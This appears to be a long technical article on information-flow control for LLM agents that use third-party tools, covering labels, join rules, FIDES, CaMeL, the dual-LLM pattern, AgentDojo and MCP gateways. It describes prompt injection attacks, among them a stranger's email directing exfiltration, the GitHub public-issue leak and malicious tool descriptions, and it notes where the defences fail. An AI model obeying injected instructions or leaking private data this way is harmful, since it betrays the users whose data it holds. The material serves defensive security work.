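# Information-flow security for LLM agents with third-party tools: wrapping tool calls or running generated code inside the security layer

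## How agents with outside tools leak data, and what labels can stop

Information-flow control is a computer security technique that restricts where data may go after a program has read it. The system attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label onto everything computed from that data, and checks the label before the data reaches an outside party or triggers an action. The technique dates from the 1970s, and researchers now apply it to LLM agents, programs in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools such as a mailbox search, a web browser or a payment service. In a single session, such an agent may hold private data and read text written by strangers, and it can often send messages too. A stranger may therefore be able to write text that makes the agent leak the private data.

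Engineers can add information-flow control to an agent either by wrapping checks around an existing agent's tool calls or by having the model write a program and running it in an environment that tracks or restricts every value.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the agent framework, turns some of that text into actions by running a loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes formally. The framework sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool and its parameters. The model outputs either an answer in ordinary language or a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as `read_emails(number=3)`. If the output is a tool request, the framework parses it, runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole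 conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs an answer. The loop is simple enough to write in a few dozen lines of Python, as Willison (2023) mentions having done in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*.

The model never runs anything itself. Every call passes through the framework, which could refuse it, so the framework is a natural place for a check. The problem is that before each step, the framework also joins the user's instructions and all the tool results into one string of text, which the model reads as a whole.

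An agent's tools often belong to someone else. Agents commonly connect to tools on outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server might offer access to a calendar, a code repository or a company database. Each call sends its arguments to the server, and whatever the server returns is added to the conversation.

### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails comes from a stranger and includes a sentence telling the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The framework fetches the emails and appends them to the conversation, which puts the stranger's sentence in the same string as the user's request. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, it will next request a tool call that emails the message to the outside address,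 and the framework will carry out that request like any other. Costa and colleagues use this example to introduce indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in data the agent reads are meant to change what it does. In direct prompt injection, the user supplies the hostile instruction (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*).

Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, or filter them out of incoming text. These measures help, but they depend on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests in which staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and British colleagues attacked an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to injection. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest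 attack written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The model is now old, but an attacker can tailor text to a newer one in the same way.

Another common safeguard is to ask the user to approve each action. Willison expected this to fail, because people who see the same dialogue box all day learn to click "OK". Fixed permission rules, such as a list of folders the agent may open, have a different weakness. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can read a secret in one step and send it away in a later one, even though the rules permit each step on its own. To catch this, the system needs a record of the first step when it checks the second.

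### Labels and the rule for combining them

An integrity label records whether data comes from a trusted source or could have been written by an attacker. A confidentiality label records who may read the data. In the simplest version, the integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is either public or secret.

When a program computes something from two pieces of data, the result must carry a label at least as restrictive as each input's label. Dorothy Denning formalized this rule in 1976 in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. In her model, the labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, or join, written ⊔. The join of the two input labels is the least restrictive label the result can carry.

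Costa and colleagues work an example in which a confidentiality label is the set of people allowed to read the data. Users A, B and C may read document x, and users B, C and D may read document y. Someone then makes a summary of both. A may not see y, so A may not see the summary; D may not see x, so neither may D. The join is the intersection of the two sets:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

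Integrity labels combine in the opposite way. If the label lists the people who could have written the data, the join is the union, because anyone who could have altered either document could have altered the summary. With the same two sets as writers, the summary's label would be {A, B, C, D}. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in their survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, trace the treatment of integrity as the mirror image of confidentiality to Biba.

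In an agent the most important mixture is the conversation itself. Any word in the prompt could have influenced the model's next output, and nobody can reliably say which words did. The cautious course is to give that output the context label, the most restrictive combination of the labels of everything the model has read so far. A policy check, a fixed rule outside the model, then compares the label with the requested call. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

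- The agent may take a consequential action, such as sending an email or paying a bill, only if the request and all its arguments are trusted.
- The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

Under the second rule alone, injected text from a stranger could still steer the agent, but only into sending data to people who are allowed to see it. Under the first rule alone, secrets can still leave, but only through requests made in a trusted context, which Costa and colleagues treat as intentional. The table shows what both rules together allow for each of the four possible context labels. In the table, an email counts as consequential and a web search as harmless in itself, though outsiders can see the search terms.

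| Context label | Example of what the model has read | Send an email? | Search the web? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | The user's request alone | Yes, to anyone | Yes |
| Trusted, secret | A record from a company database | Only to permitted readers | No |
| Untrusted, public | A public web page | No | Yes |
| Untrusted, secret | A stranger's message in a private mailbox | No | No |

These rules stop the theft in the project email example. Once the agent has read the stranger's message, its context is untrusted and the framework refuses to send anything to the outside address. But it also refuses to send the manager the summary the user asked for. Security researchers knew about this problem long before language models. Sabelfeld and Myers call it label creep, in which labels tend to grow more restrictive as a program runs, until the system is too strict to be of much use. Much of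 the design work in agent security goes into keeping untrusted text out of the context so that the context label can stay low.

### Explicit flows, implicit flows and noninterference

Copying a secret into an email is an explicit flow, because the data itself moves to the destination. Information can also escape through an implicit flow, where no data moves but someone can infer the secret from which actions a program took. Denning's example is the one-line program `if a = 0 then b := 0`. If b starts out nonzero, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. An agent produces an implicit flow whenever it chooses its next tool based on something private. If it contacts a particular clinic's booking service only when a medical letter contains a certain diagnosis, the clinic learns something from the contact alone.

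Noninterference is the strict standard that rules out both kinds of flow. For confidentiality, two runs that differ only in their secret inputs must look identical to an outside observer. For integrity, two runs that differ only in their untrusted inputs must have the same effect on whatever the system protects. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that this is hard to enforce by monitoring a program as it runs, because noninterference is a property of all possible runs together and a monitor observes only one.

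Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents. It would come close to forbidding every publicly visible tool call after the first call that might read a secret. They aim for a weaker property, explicit secrecy. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ when two states of the agent's data agree on everything public, and let g stand for the effect on the data of one particular sequence of steps. Explicit secrecy demands that

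g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) whenever d₁ ≈ d₂.

Explicit secrecy requires that the same steps, carried out on data with different secrets, leave the same public results. Because the definition holds the steps fixed, it does not cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of steps, nor does it cover timing or message length. It also concerns only where secrets go, so on its own it would not keep a stranger's text from steering the agent into some other harmful action. Costa and colleagues therefore combine it with safety properties, which are rules about which actions the agent may take that a monitor can check during a single run. They argue that the combination stops most practical injection attacks, though an attacker who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still infer a limited amount from the agent's choices.

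### Two meanings of "capability"

The literature on agents uses the word "capability" in two senses. In the older sense, a capability is an unforgeable token that grants access to a resource. For example, a program can open a file only if it holds the token for that file. Operating systems such as Hydra and Fuchsia use these capabilities. Odersky and colleagues build on object capabilities, a version in which the tokens are ordinary values in a programming language.

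CaMeL, an agent system from Google DeepMind, tags each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it, according to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. CaMeL's designers call these tags "capabilities" as well, but a tag does not itself grant access. It is a label in the sense described above, and has an effect only when a policy check reads it.

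### Splitting the model in two

The usual way to keep untrusted text out of the context comes from the "dual LLM" pattern, which Willison proposed in an April 2023 post. A planning model, which Willison called the privileged LLM, takes the user's request and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model handles untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program between them, the controller, stores the text under variable names and shows the planning model only the names.

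If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the planning model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The planning model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and reports that it exists. Finally, the planning model requests that the controller display `$VAR2` to the user. An instruction hidden in the email cannot change the plan, because the planning model never receives the text of the email or the summary. Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the planning model.

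Willison called the scheme "pretty bad", mostly because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The CaMeL paper later identified a security gap as well: the scheme protects the choice of actions but not their arguments. For example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and an attacker who has written in the notes can get it to return a different one. The agent then follows the plan and sends the document to the wrong person.

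Labels close this gap because an address extracted from untrusted notes is also labeled untrusted. A rule that emails may go only to trusted recipients would then stop the message or refer it to the user. Both designs below combine such labels with the split between models.

### Two places to put the checks

The first design leaves the agent loop unchanged and adds wrapper code around the tool calls. Before each call, the wrapper checks the labels on the request and its arguments against the policy. After the call, it labels the result. It can also store an untrusted result in a variable, as Willison's controller does, to keep the untrusted content out of the planning model's context. The planning model still chooses one step at a time and can react to whatever it is allowed to see. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses roughly this design.

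In the second design, the planning model writes a program for the task, and a special environment runs it. CaMeL uses a tracking interpreter, which keeps a label on every value and checks the labels at each tool call. TACIT, by Odersky and colleagues, uses a compiler to reject unsafe programs before they start. At least in the basic form of CaMeL, the planning model fixes the plan before the program handles any untrusted data. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes this "code-then-execute" pattern as an improved version of the dual-LLM idea, because the system can track tainted data through the entire program.

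A sandbox is an isolated place to run code. It limits which files and network addresses the code can reach but does not label data, so a sandbox alone is neither design. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send out a secret in a plausible message. Sabelfeld and Myers made the same criticism of the sandbox for Java applets, small programs that a browser downloads and runs. A malicious applet could leak data to the server it came from, because the sandbox allowed that connection. A sandbox around either design is still useful for containing code that tries to get past the checks.

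### AgentDojo, the common test

Much of the evidence on these designs comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built at ETH Zurich. It simulates four work settings for an agent and fills them with invented data such as emails, bank transactions and hotel listings. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and injection goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. A test case pairs one user task with one injection goal from the same setting and plants the attacker's instruction in data the agent will read while doing the user task.

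| Setting | User tasks | Injection goals | Attacked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (hotels, flights, restaurants) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

These figures are for version 1.2.1. The injection goals follow the list in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a public implementation of the benchmark. The case count comes from *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection. The first version had 27 goals and 629 cases, and all the later additions were in Workspace. The US AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* describes one of the additions, mass data theft. Attack rates from early and late papers therefore do not always refer to the same cases.

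AgentDojo measures three things. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task properly. The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code computes all three by inspecting the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account, because a language model acting as judge might fall for the same injection. Inspect Evals lists GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at 69% benign utility with a 48% attack success rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at 89% and 7%. Both results come from one standard attack text, so they are weak evidence of how the models would fare against an attacker who adapts.

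## Labelling third-party tools and setting rules for their use

Before either design can check a tool call, someone has to decide what label the tool's results carry and what data the tool may receive. Depending on the system, that person is the developer who connects the tool, an administrator, or the author of the tool's server. If that person mistakenly labels secret results as public, even a flawless policy check will let the agent publish them.

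### How a result gets its label

Costa and colleagues give a general rule. The label of a result is the join of the labels of everything that could have shaped it: the model's decision to make the call, the arguments, and any stored data the tool may have read. In symbols,

ℓ(result) = ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(data the tool may read)

Anything the tool writes to storage gets the same label.

The rule is safe but can give data a stricter label than it needs. Because a search tool may read the whole mailbox, even a harmless newsletter would come back with the label of the mailbox's most confidential message. FIDES avoids this by letting a tool label separate parts of its result. Tools usually return structured data, such as a list of emails that each have a sender, a subject and a body. A label on any part covers everything inside it, so the tool can label the whole list, each email, or only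 an email's body.

Microsoft has since built an experimental version of FIDES into Agent Framework, its software library for writing agents. The library's documentation describes three ways to label a tool's result, in order of priority.

The preferred way is to label each item as the tool returns it. The documentation's example is a tool that reads issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on a GitHub code repository. The tool marks every issue as untrusted, because anyone could have written it. It then looks up whether the repository is public and labels the issue public or private to match. Only code that runs during the call can do that lookup. Labelling by item also lets one call return items with different labels, such as an employee's comment marked trusted and a stranger's marked untrusted.

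A developer can instead declare one integrity label for everything a tool returns. For example, a single line can mark all of a web fetcher's output as untrusted. This suits tools that bring in new data, but the declared label replaces the labels of the arguments instead of joining with them. If a developer declared a translation tool trusted, a stranger's email would become trusted text as soon as the agent had it translated. Security researchers call it endorsement when someone deliberately decides to treat untrusted data as trusted, but here it would happen by accident.

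If a tool has neither kind of label, its results inherit the combined label of its arguments. This works for a tool that only transforms its input. For example, a summary of an untrusted document is labelled untrusted. It fails for a tool that fetches outside data. If a user asks about the weather in Leeds, the search term comes from the user's trusted request, so the search results would inherit a trusted label even though strangers wrote them.

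### Tools that nobody labelled

Developers will forget to label some tools, and Microsoft has published two different defaults for the output of those tools. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft's May post announcing the feature, gives the default as trusted and public. In the post, Microsoft asked readers whether untrusted would be a better default. The documentation now gives the default as untrusted and public, and lists a `default_integrity` setting that is preset to untrusted.

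The documentation is the better guide to current behaviour. It describes the stricter default that the post had suggested, and nothing since appears to have reversed it. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's release notes, lists no change to this default in Python versions 1.20 (released 2 October) to 1.26 (13 November).

The documentation also describes undeclared tools as inheriting the labels of their arguments, and it is unclear how that fits with a fixed default. It describes any individual piece of content without a label as trusted and public, on the assumption that the developer wrote it. Labelling every tool explicitly is the only way to avoid both ambiguities.

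To see what the defaults allow, suppose a developer forgets to label two tools. One reads a web page that contains an injected instruction, and the other reads customer records from a company database.

| Default for unlabelled results | The web page | The customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | The context stays trusted, so the agent can still take consequential actions | The records count as public, so the agent can post them |
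| Untrusted, public | The context becomes untrusted, so consequential actions stop | The records count as public, so a tool that checks only confidentiality can post them |
| Untrusted, private | Consequential actions stop | Public posting stops |

Microsoft's description of the current default as one that "fails closed", meaning that a mistake leads to a refusal, is true for injected instructions but not for secrets. A developer can get the behaviour in the last row by also changing the default confidentiality to private. But then any tool the developer forgot to label, even one that returns the time of day, stops the agent from posting publicly for the rest of the run.

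Unlabelled text can also enter the prompt by other routes, and several of the changes that Releasebot lists deal with these. When the agent discovers MCP tools partway through a session, version 1.20 applies security labels to them before the model can call them. Version 1.25 refuses a call if the tool's policy is invalid. Version 1.26 classifies unlabelled messages from an earlier conversation conservatively, and lets developers supply a function that labels text from context providers, which add material to the prompt without a tool call. The feature had been public for more than four months when the first of these fixes arrived, so anyone running an older version should assume that some text reaches the model without a proper label.

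### Two rules for a call

Once results have labels, each tool needs a rule about the calls it will accept. Costa and colleagues state the two basic rules precisely. For a consequential call, the join of the label on the model's decision and the labels on all the arguments must be trusted. A single untrusted argument is therefore enough to stop the call. For a call that sends data, let S be the set of people who may read the data and R the set of people who can read the channel. The agent may send the data only if

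R ⊆ S

so that everyone who would receive it already has permission.

Someone still has to decide which tools are consequential and who can read each channel. Agent Framework reduces this to two settings. Developers can make a tool refuse to run in an untrusted context, which Microsoft recommends for anything that writes files or changes live systems. They can also cap the confidentiality of the context in which a tool will run. The levels are public, private and "user identity", the highest, which covers credentials and personal data. For example, a tool that comments on public issues gets a cap of public. These levels are easy to assign, but they can't express that one colleague may see a document and another may not, which requires a label that lists the readers.

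Some rules need to set different requirements for different arguments of the same tool. When an agent sends a message containing web search results, for example, the message will be untrusted. Costa and colleagues suggest a rule that allows this but requires the decision to send and the choice of recipient to be trusted. An attacker could then influence what the recipient reads but not choose the recipient.

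Links and images in an agent's answer are also easy to overlook as output channels. If the user's software loads them automatically, their web addresses can carry data to whoever runs the site. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about adding these checks to real products, recommends treating links as public channels unless they point to hosts on an approved list.

### The mailbox example

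The same article gives an example of a leak that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in his inbox. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another, from Marco, asks about those figures, which he isn't allowed to see yet. An agent trying to be helpful might use Priya's email to answer Marco's question.

Each email carries a label listing the people who may read it, which here means its sender and recipient. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes could draw on either, so its reply carries the join of the two labels:

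{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the resulting set, so the agent can't send the reply to him on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the email's label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The reply's label would then have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent it without asking.

In the example, everything the agent writes after reading both emails is labelled {Alex}, so the rule blocks even a reply telling Marco to wait for the announcement. It also blocks a thank-you note to Priya, since she has no right to read Marco's email. The agent could have replied to Marco before opening Priya's email, but the person who asked it to clear the inbox has no reason to think about reading order. Finer labels and hidden variables reduce how much the rule blocks.

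### Robust declassification

Users sometimes want to share something with a person who couldn't see it before. For example, Alex might ask the agent to send a confidential plan to a new consultant. Under the strict reader rule, the agent would have to refuse or ask for approval, even though Alex asked for this. Sending the plan requires declassification, a deliberate decision to treat secret data as less secret. It is hard to tell Alex's decision apart from one that an attacker planted.

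Robust declassification allows a release only when untrusted data could not have caused it. Costa and colleagues point out that enforcing the first rule without the second gives a form of robust declassification, because the system then treats any release made in a trusted context as intended by the user.

That assumption can fail. Costa and colleagues themselves note that models misread their users and make unnecessary calls even when all the data is trusted. In the mailbox example, Alex never meant to tell Marco the sales figures, yet robust declassification would let the reply go out if the company labels email between colleagues as trusted, though not if it labels all email untrusted. Robust declassification protects against attackers, so a company also worried about honest mistakes needs to keep the reader rule in force in trusted contexts too.

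### Carrying labels and rules over MCP

When a tool runs on someone else's server, the server has to send labels along with the results. Microsoft puts labels in `_meta`, an existing MCP field for extra information. The agent framework labels the arguments it sends, and the server labels the results it returns. A program that doesn't recognise the labels can ignore them and work as before. The format is Microsoft's own, but the company says it will work with the MCP community towards a common proposal.

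Each label in the field has an address written in JSONPath, a notation for pointing to part of a structured message. The address `$` means the whole message, and `$.arguments.content` means the argument called `content`. A label on one part also covers the parts inside it, unless they have their own labels. A container without a label takes one from its contents.

A server can send the rule for using a tool in the same way. When it lists its tools, it can attach a policy to each one or name a well-known policy. The policies in Microsoft's prototype use Rego, a language for writing access rules, and each returns one of three decisions: allow the call, deny it, or refer it to a person.

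Microsoft's example is a policy for a tool that posts to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat service. The request contains a message about a product announcement that only two people may read, and the context label is untrusted. The policy applies robust declassification as follows:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the call.
2. If it is untrusted, fetch the list of channel members from the Teams server and compare it with the permitted readers of the message. If every member may read the message, allow the call.
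3. If any member may not, refer the call to the user and list the members who would gain access.

Here the context is untrusted, so a third person in the channel would trigger a request for approval. The request would show the user exactly who was about to learn about the announcement, which is much more useful than a generic question about whether the agent may send a message. Microsoft made this possible by extending Rego so that a policy can look up labels and call tools that only read data from the same server.

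GitHub's MCP server already returns labels if the user enables them with a line in the configuration. Microsoft and GitHub added them partly in response to a published attack. In the attack, a stranger opens an issue in a public repository asking for information from a private one, and an agent with access to both copies the information into a public comment. If a repository is public, the server now marks its content as untrusted and public. Content from a private repository gets the labels trusted and private. An agent that has read both has an untrusted, private context, and a policy stops it from posting publicly. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can finish without interruption.

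These labels are simple enough to be useful, but they mark everything in a private repository as "trusted", even though it can contain bug reports copied from customers, code from outside libraries, and files written by contractors. The label is based on who has access to the repository, which is only a rough guide to who wrote the text. GitHub's server also puts a single label on the whole result, so a maintainer's comment and a stranger's comment in the same public issue get the same label.

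### Servers that supply no labels

Most MCP servers send no labels at all. For these, Microsoft has released a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the servers and adds the missing information. For each tool, someone has to supply three things:

- a schema describing the structure of the results, which agents that write code also need
- a Python function that works out the labels of the results from the labels of the arguments
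- a Rego policy for calls to the tool, or a choice of one of the built-in policies

So far the gateway supports selected tools from Work IQ, Microsoft's own set of servers for workplace data. Three items per tool is manageable for a company that approves a few dozen tools, but it doesn't scale to the open market. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) cites a directory that listed more than 16,000 MCP servers in July 2025.

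A cheaper option is to infer labels and rules from annotations that MCP servers can already attach to their tools. One annotation marks a tool as read-only, another marks it as destructive, and a third marks it as "open world", meaning that it deals with outside parties. Microsoft suggests these rules:

| Annotation | Rule for calls |
|---|---|
| Read-only, closed world | Always allow |
| Read-only, open world | Allow only if all the arguments are public |
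| Destructive | Ask the user |

The second rule covers web searches, where the search terms could reveal a secret. For labels, Microsoft suggests assuming that every argument may show up in the result. It also suggests marking results as untrusted if they come from open-world tools and as private if they come from tools that require a login. This takes almost no work, but the categories are crude. A developer might reasonably describe a search of the company mailbox as closed-world, because it contacts nobody outside. These rules would then not label the search results as untrusted, even though the mailbox contains text from strangers.

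SAMOS, which Ntousakis built at Brown University, also uses a gateway but labels tools instead of data. A developer or administrator gives each tool two confidentiality labels, one for what it reads and one for where it writes, and sets each to high or low. The gateway keeps a single confidentiality level for the session and compares each new call with it. Optional annotations list the network addresses, files and programs that a tool needs. Ntousakis calls these capabilities, but they are closer to a list of permissions than to either meaning of the word used so far.

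Ntousakis tested SAMOS on the GitHub attack. After the agent reads the malicious issue, the session has a low confidentiality level, so SAMOS blocks the agent when it tries to read a private repository. Microsoft's policy allows that read and blocks the public comment that would follow. SAMOS stops the attack earlier, but it would also stop an agent from reading a public bug report and then checking private code to answer its user privately. SAMOS also has no integrity labels. Its confidentiality check would not stop an injected instruction to damage the public repository, because that would involve no private data.

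Labelling by tool is also difficult with GitHub, because the same tool reads files from public and private repositories. Both remedies that Ntousakis considers have drawbacks. The tool's developer could change it to report the confidentiality of each file it returns, but this amounts to going back to labels on data. Alternatively, the developer could split it into one tool for public files and another for private files. The gateway could then give each tool a fixed label, but the model would have to pick the right tool. Ntousakis reports only this one case study, so SAMOS is evidence that coarse labels can stop a known attack, but it provides little evidence of how often they would interfere with ordinary work.

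### Whom the labels rely on

All these schemes rely on some part of the system being trustworthy. Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages, the model, the system's instructions and the tool descriptions, and assume that the attacker can only tamper with the data that tools fetch. Ntousakis assumes that the tools behave correctly and are not designed to leak data.

The assumption about descriptions is the hardest to defend when tools come from third parties. The tool's author writes the description and the framework puts it into the prompt, so it can influence the model just as a stranger's email can. In the formal model that Costa and colleagues use, the label on the model's output is

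ℓ(output) = ℓ(conversation) ⊔ ℓ(tool descriptions)

FIDES labels tool descriptions as trusted and public. If it labelled third-party descriptions as untrusted, the context would be untrusted from the first step and the agent could never take a consequential action. The design therefore needs someone to vet the descriptions before the agent sees them.

That vetting is often poor. In *Les Dissonances*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues studied agents with one malicious tool among many legitimate ones. They tested 66 real tools from the repositories of LangChain and Llama-Index, two widely used agent frameworks. For at least 75% of them, a malicious tool could insert itself into the agent's work alongside the real one, largely because agents choose tools based on the tools' own descriptions. Of these vulnerable tools, 72% also let the malicious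 tool collect private information, and 68% let it corrupt information the agent was using. The existing protections the researchers tried were ineffective.

Such a tool could plausibly end up in an agent. Li and colleagues note that LangChain's documentation recommends importing tools in bundles, that outside contributors write many of them, and that some popular platforms publish tools without any review. A tool can also load its description from a remote server while it is in use, so the model may see different text from what the developer approved at installation.

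The integrity rule gives no protection against a malicious tool's description, because the system has already marked that text as trusted. Robust declassification increases the risk because it skips the reader check in a trusted context, so a call induced by the description could send secrets out as if the user had asked for it. The strict reader rule still helps if the policy counts the server's operator among the readers of every argument sent to that server, because the tool would then receive only data that its operator may see. Microsoft's suggestion to send only public arguments to open-world tools works in this way, but the server itself supplies the annotation that marks a tool as open-world.

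In *PrISM*, a Princeton senior thesis, Anderson (2026) tries to cover the gap by combining labels with a detector. The PrISM proxy for MCP tracks integrity labels, applies a strict policy to tool calls, and uses a language model to look for malicious instructions in tool descriptions. GPT-5.4-mini, the best value of the three models tested, had a ROC AUC of 0.985, meaning that it would rate a random poisoned description as more suspicious than a random clean one about 98.5% of the time.

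On InjecAgent, a set of tests for indirect prompt injection, PrISM cut the worst-case attack success rate from 67.75% to 0.13%, though the agent could do less on its own. A drop of about this size is expected from a strict integrity rule, which refuses the calls that these attacks need. The result does not show that the system can handle a malicious server. That part of the defence depends on the detector, a learned filter, and attackers can write text that gets past such filters.

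Isolation can limit some of the damage. Ntousakis suggests running each server in a container that allows only the access it needs, so that a calculator, for instance, has no network connection and can't read files. This works for servers that run on the user's machine, but it doesn't protect against a remote server, whose operator can keep or forward whatever the agent sends.

Labels from a server are still useful because an honest server can supply facts that the agent can't easily find out, such as whether a repository is private or who received an email. Without these facts, the gateway has to rely on guesses, and cautious guesses block useful work. But a label is only a claim by whoever runs the server. It doesn't prove that the text is free of injected instructions or that its stated author wrote it, and it doesn't show what the operator does with the arguments it receives. The same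 is true of policies and the facts they depend on. For example, the Teams policy gets its list of channel members from the Teams server.

Microsoft says the policy engine can give firm guarantees because it relies on labels that an attacker can't manipulate. That holds when the attacker writes an email or a GitHub issue and an honest server labels it. But an attacker who runs the server also writes the labels, so the client has to get its labels from another source.

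## Wrapping the tool calls of an existing agent

Once tools return labelled results and have rules for their use, the agent framework needs a wrapper that applies the labels and rules. FIDES is the best-documented system of this kind. Microsoft has built versions of it into Agent Framework and, with GitHub, into Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal.

### One label for the whole conversation

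Costa and colleagues take the ordinary agent loop and add one piece of state, the context label. The loop then works as follows:

1. The context label starts as trusted and public, because the model has read only the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request.
2. The framework sends the conversation to the model, and the wrapper gives the model's output the context label.
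3. If the output is a tool call, the wrapper checks the labels on the call and its arguments against the tool's policy. The tool runs only if the policy allows it.
4. The wrapper labels the result, using the join rule from the previous section.
5. The framework adds the result to the conversation, and the wrapper raises the context label to cover it. The loop then returns to step 2, until the model answers the user.

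In symbols, step 5 is

ℓ(context) ← ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(result)

A refused call ends the run in the formal algorithm, but in the version Costa and colleagues tested, the wrapper returns a message about the refusal instead, so the model can try something else.

A join can keep a label the same or make it more restrictive, but it can never relax it. One untrusted result therefore restricts everything the agent does afterwards. Costa and colleagues show this with a simple task: summarise the top three emails in a mailbox and send the summary to someone on Slack, a workplace chat service. A basic planner, which puts every result straight into the conversation, needs two calls:

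1. `read_emails(number=3)`
2. `send_message(to=user, message=summary)`

The planning model writes the summary, so it has to read the emails first. Anyone can send an email, so the result of the first call is untrusted, and so is the context from then on. If the policy requires a trusted context for sending messages, the wrapper refuses the second call even if all three emails are harmless, because it checks only their label. Reading something trusted afterwards doesn't make the context trusted again. If the user had also asked for a calendar entry, the agent could no longer create that either.

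### Hiding results in variables

FIDES avoids much of this by keeping restrictive data out of the conversation. Like Willison's dual LLM pattern, it stores data under variable names and shows the planning model only the names. Willison's controller hides all the untrusted text it fetches, while FIDES hides data only if reading it would raise the context label.

The wrapper checks the labels on a result from the outside in. If the label on the whole result is no more restrictive than the context label, it checks each part, and then the parts of those parts. It moves any part with a more restrictive label than the context's into a new variable and leaves the variable's name in its place. A planning model that calls a tool to read emails might therefore receive a list of three messages with readable dates and variable names such as `#read_emails_0.subject` in place of the subjects. The context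 label stays the same because the model has read nothing that would change it. If the context is already untrusted, the wrapper leaves further untrusted text visible, since hiding it would have no benefit.

The planning model can use a variable's name as an argument in a later call. Just before the call, the wrapper replaces the name with the stored value, which keeps its original label. The call and its arguments can therefore have different labels. If the user had asked for the emails rather than a summary, the planning model could have requested `send_message(to=user, message=#read_emails_0)`. The decision to send and the choice of recipient would be trusted, but the message would be untrusted. A policy can allow that combination, as the previous section described.

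Some model still has to read the emails to summarise them, so FIDES gives the planning model a tool called `query_llm`, which passes a question and a list of variables to a quarantined model. The wrapper stores the answer in a new variable, labelled with the join of the context label and the labels of all the variables used. The email task now takes three calls. The first fetches the emails, which the wrapper hides in `#read_emails_0`. The second has the quarantined model summarise them, and the third sends the stored answer, `#query_llm_0`, as the Slack message.

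As in Willison's pattern, an instruction hidden in an email can't redirect the message or add another call, but it can still spoil the summary. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the message to be trusted as well, but then the agent could not send any summary of a stranger's email.

### Questions with a limited set of answers

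Hiding works well when the agent can plan the whole task in advance. Costa and colleagues call such a task data independent. For each possible state *d* of the agent's data, let *A*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve the task. The task is data independent if at least one sequence solves it in every state, so that

⋂ *A*(*d*) ≠ ∅

where the intersection runs over all the possible states. Summarising three emails meets this condition, because the same three calls work whatever the emails contain. Checking whether any of them asks for a meeting, and creating a calendar entry if so, does not. The planning model has to learn something about the emails before it can choose its next step.

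In FIDES, the planning model can read a variable with a tool called `inspect`, which adds the variable's contents to the conversation and raises the context label. After the model inspects an email, the email's label applies to the rest of the conversation, as it would with the basic planner.

Alternatively, the planning model can have the quarantined model report only whether there is a meeting request, as true or false, which reveals much less. Constrained decoding prevents the quarantined model from generating anything else. The planning model then inspects the answer and, if it is true, has the quarantined model extract the meeting details. It passes these, still hidden in a variable, to the calendar tool.

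The answer came from untrusted emails, so its integrity label is still untrusted, and a strict policy would block the calendar entry. Costa and colleagues therefore add the type of the data to its label. The types form a lattice of their own, ordered by how much information they can carry:

true/false ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

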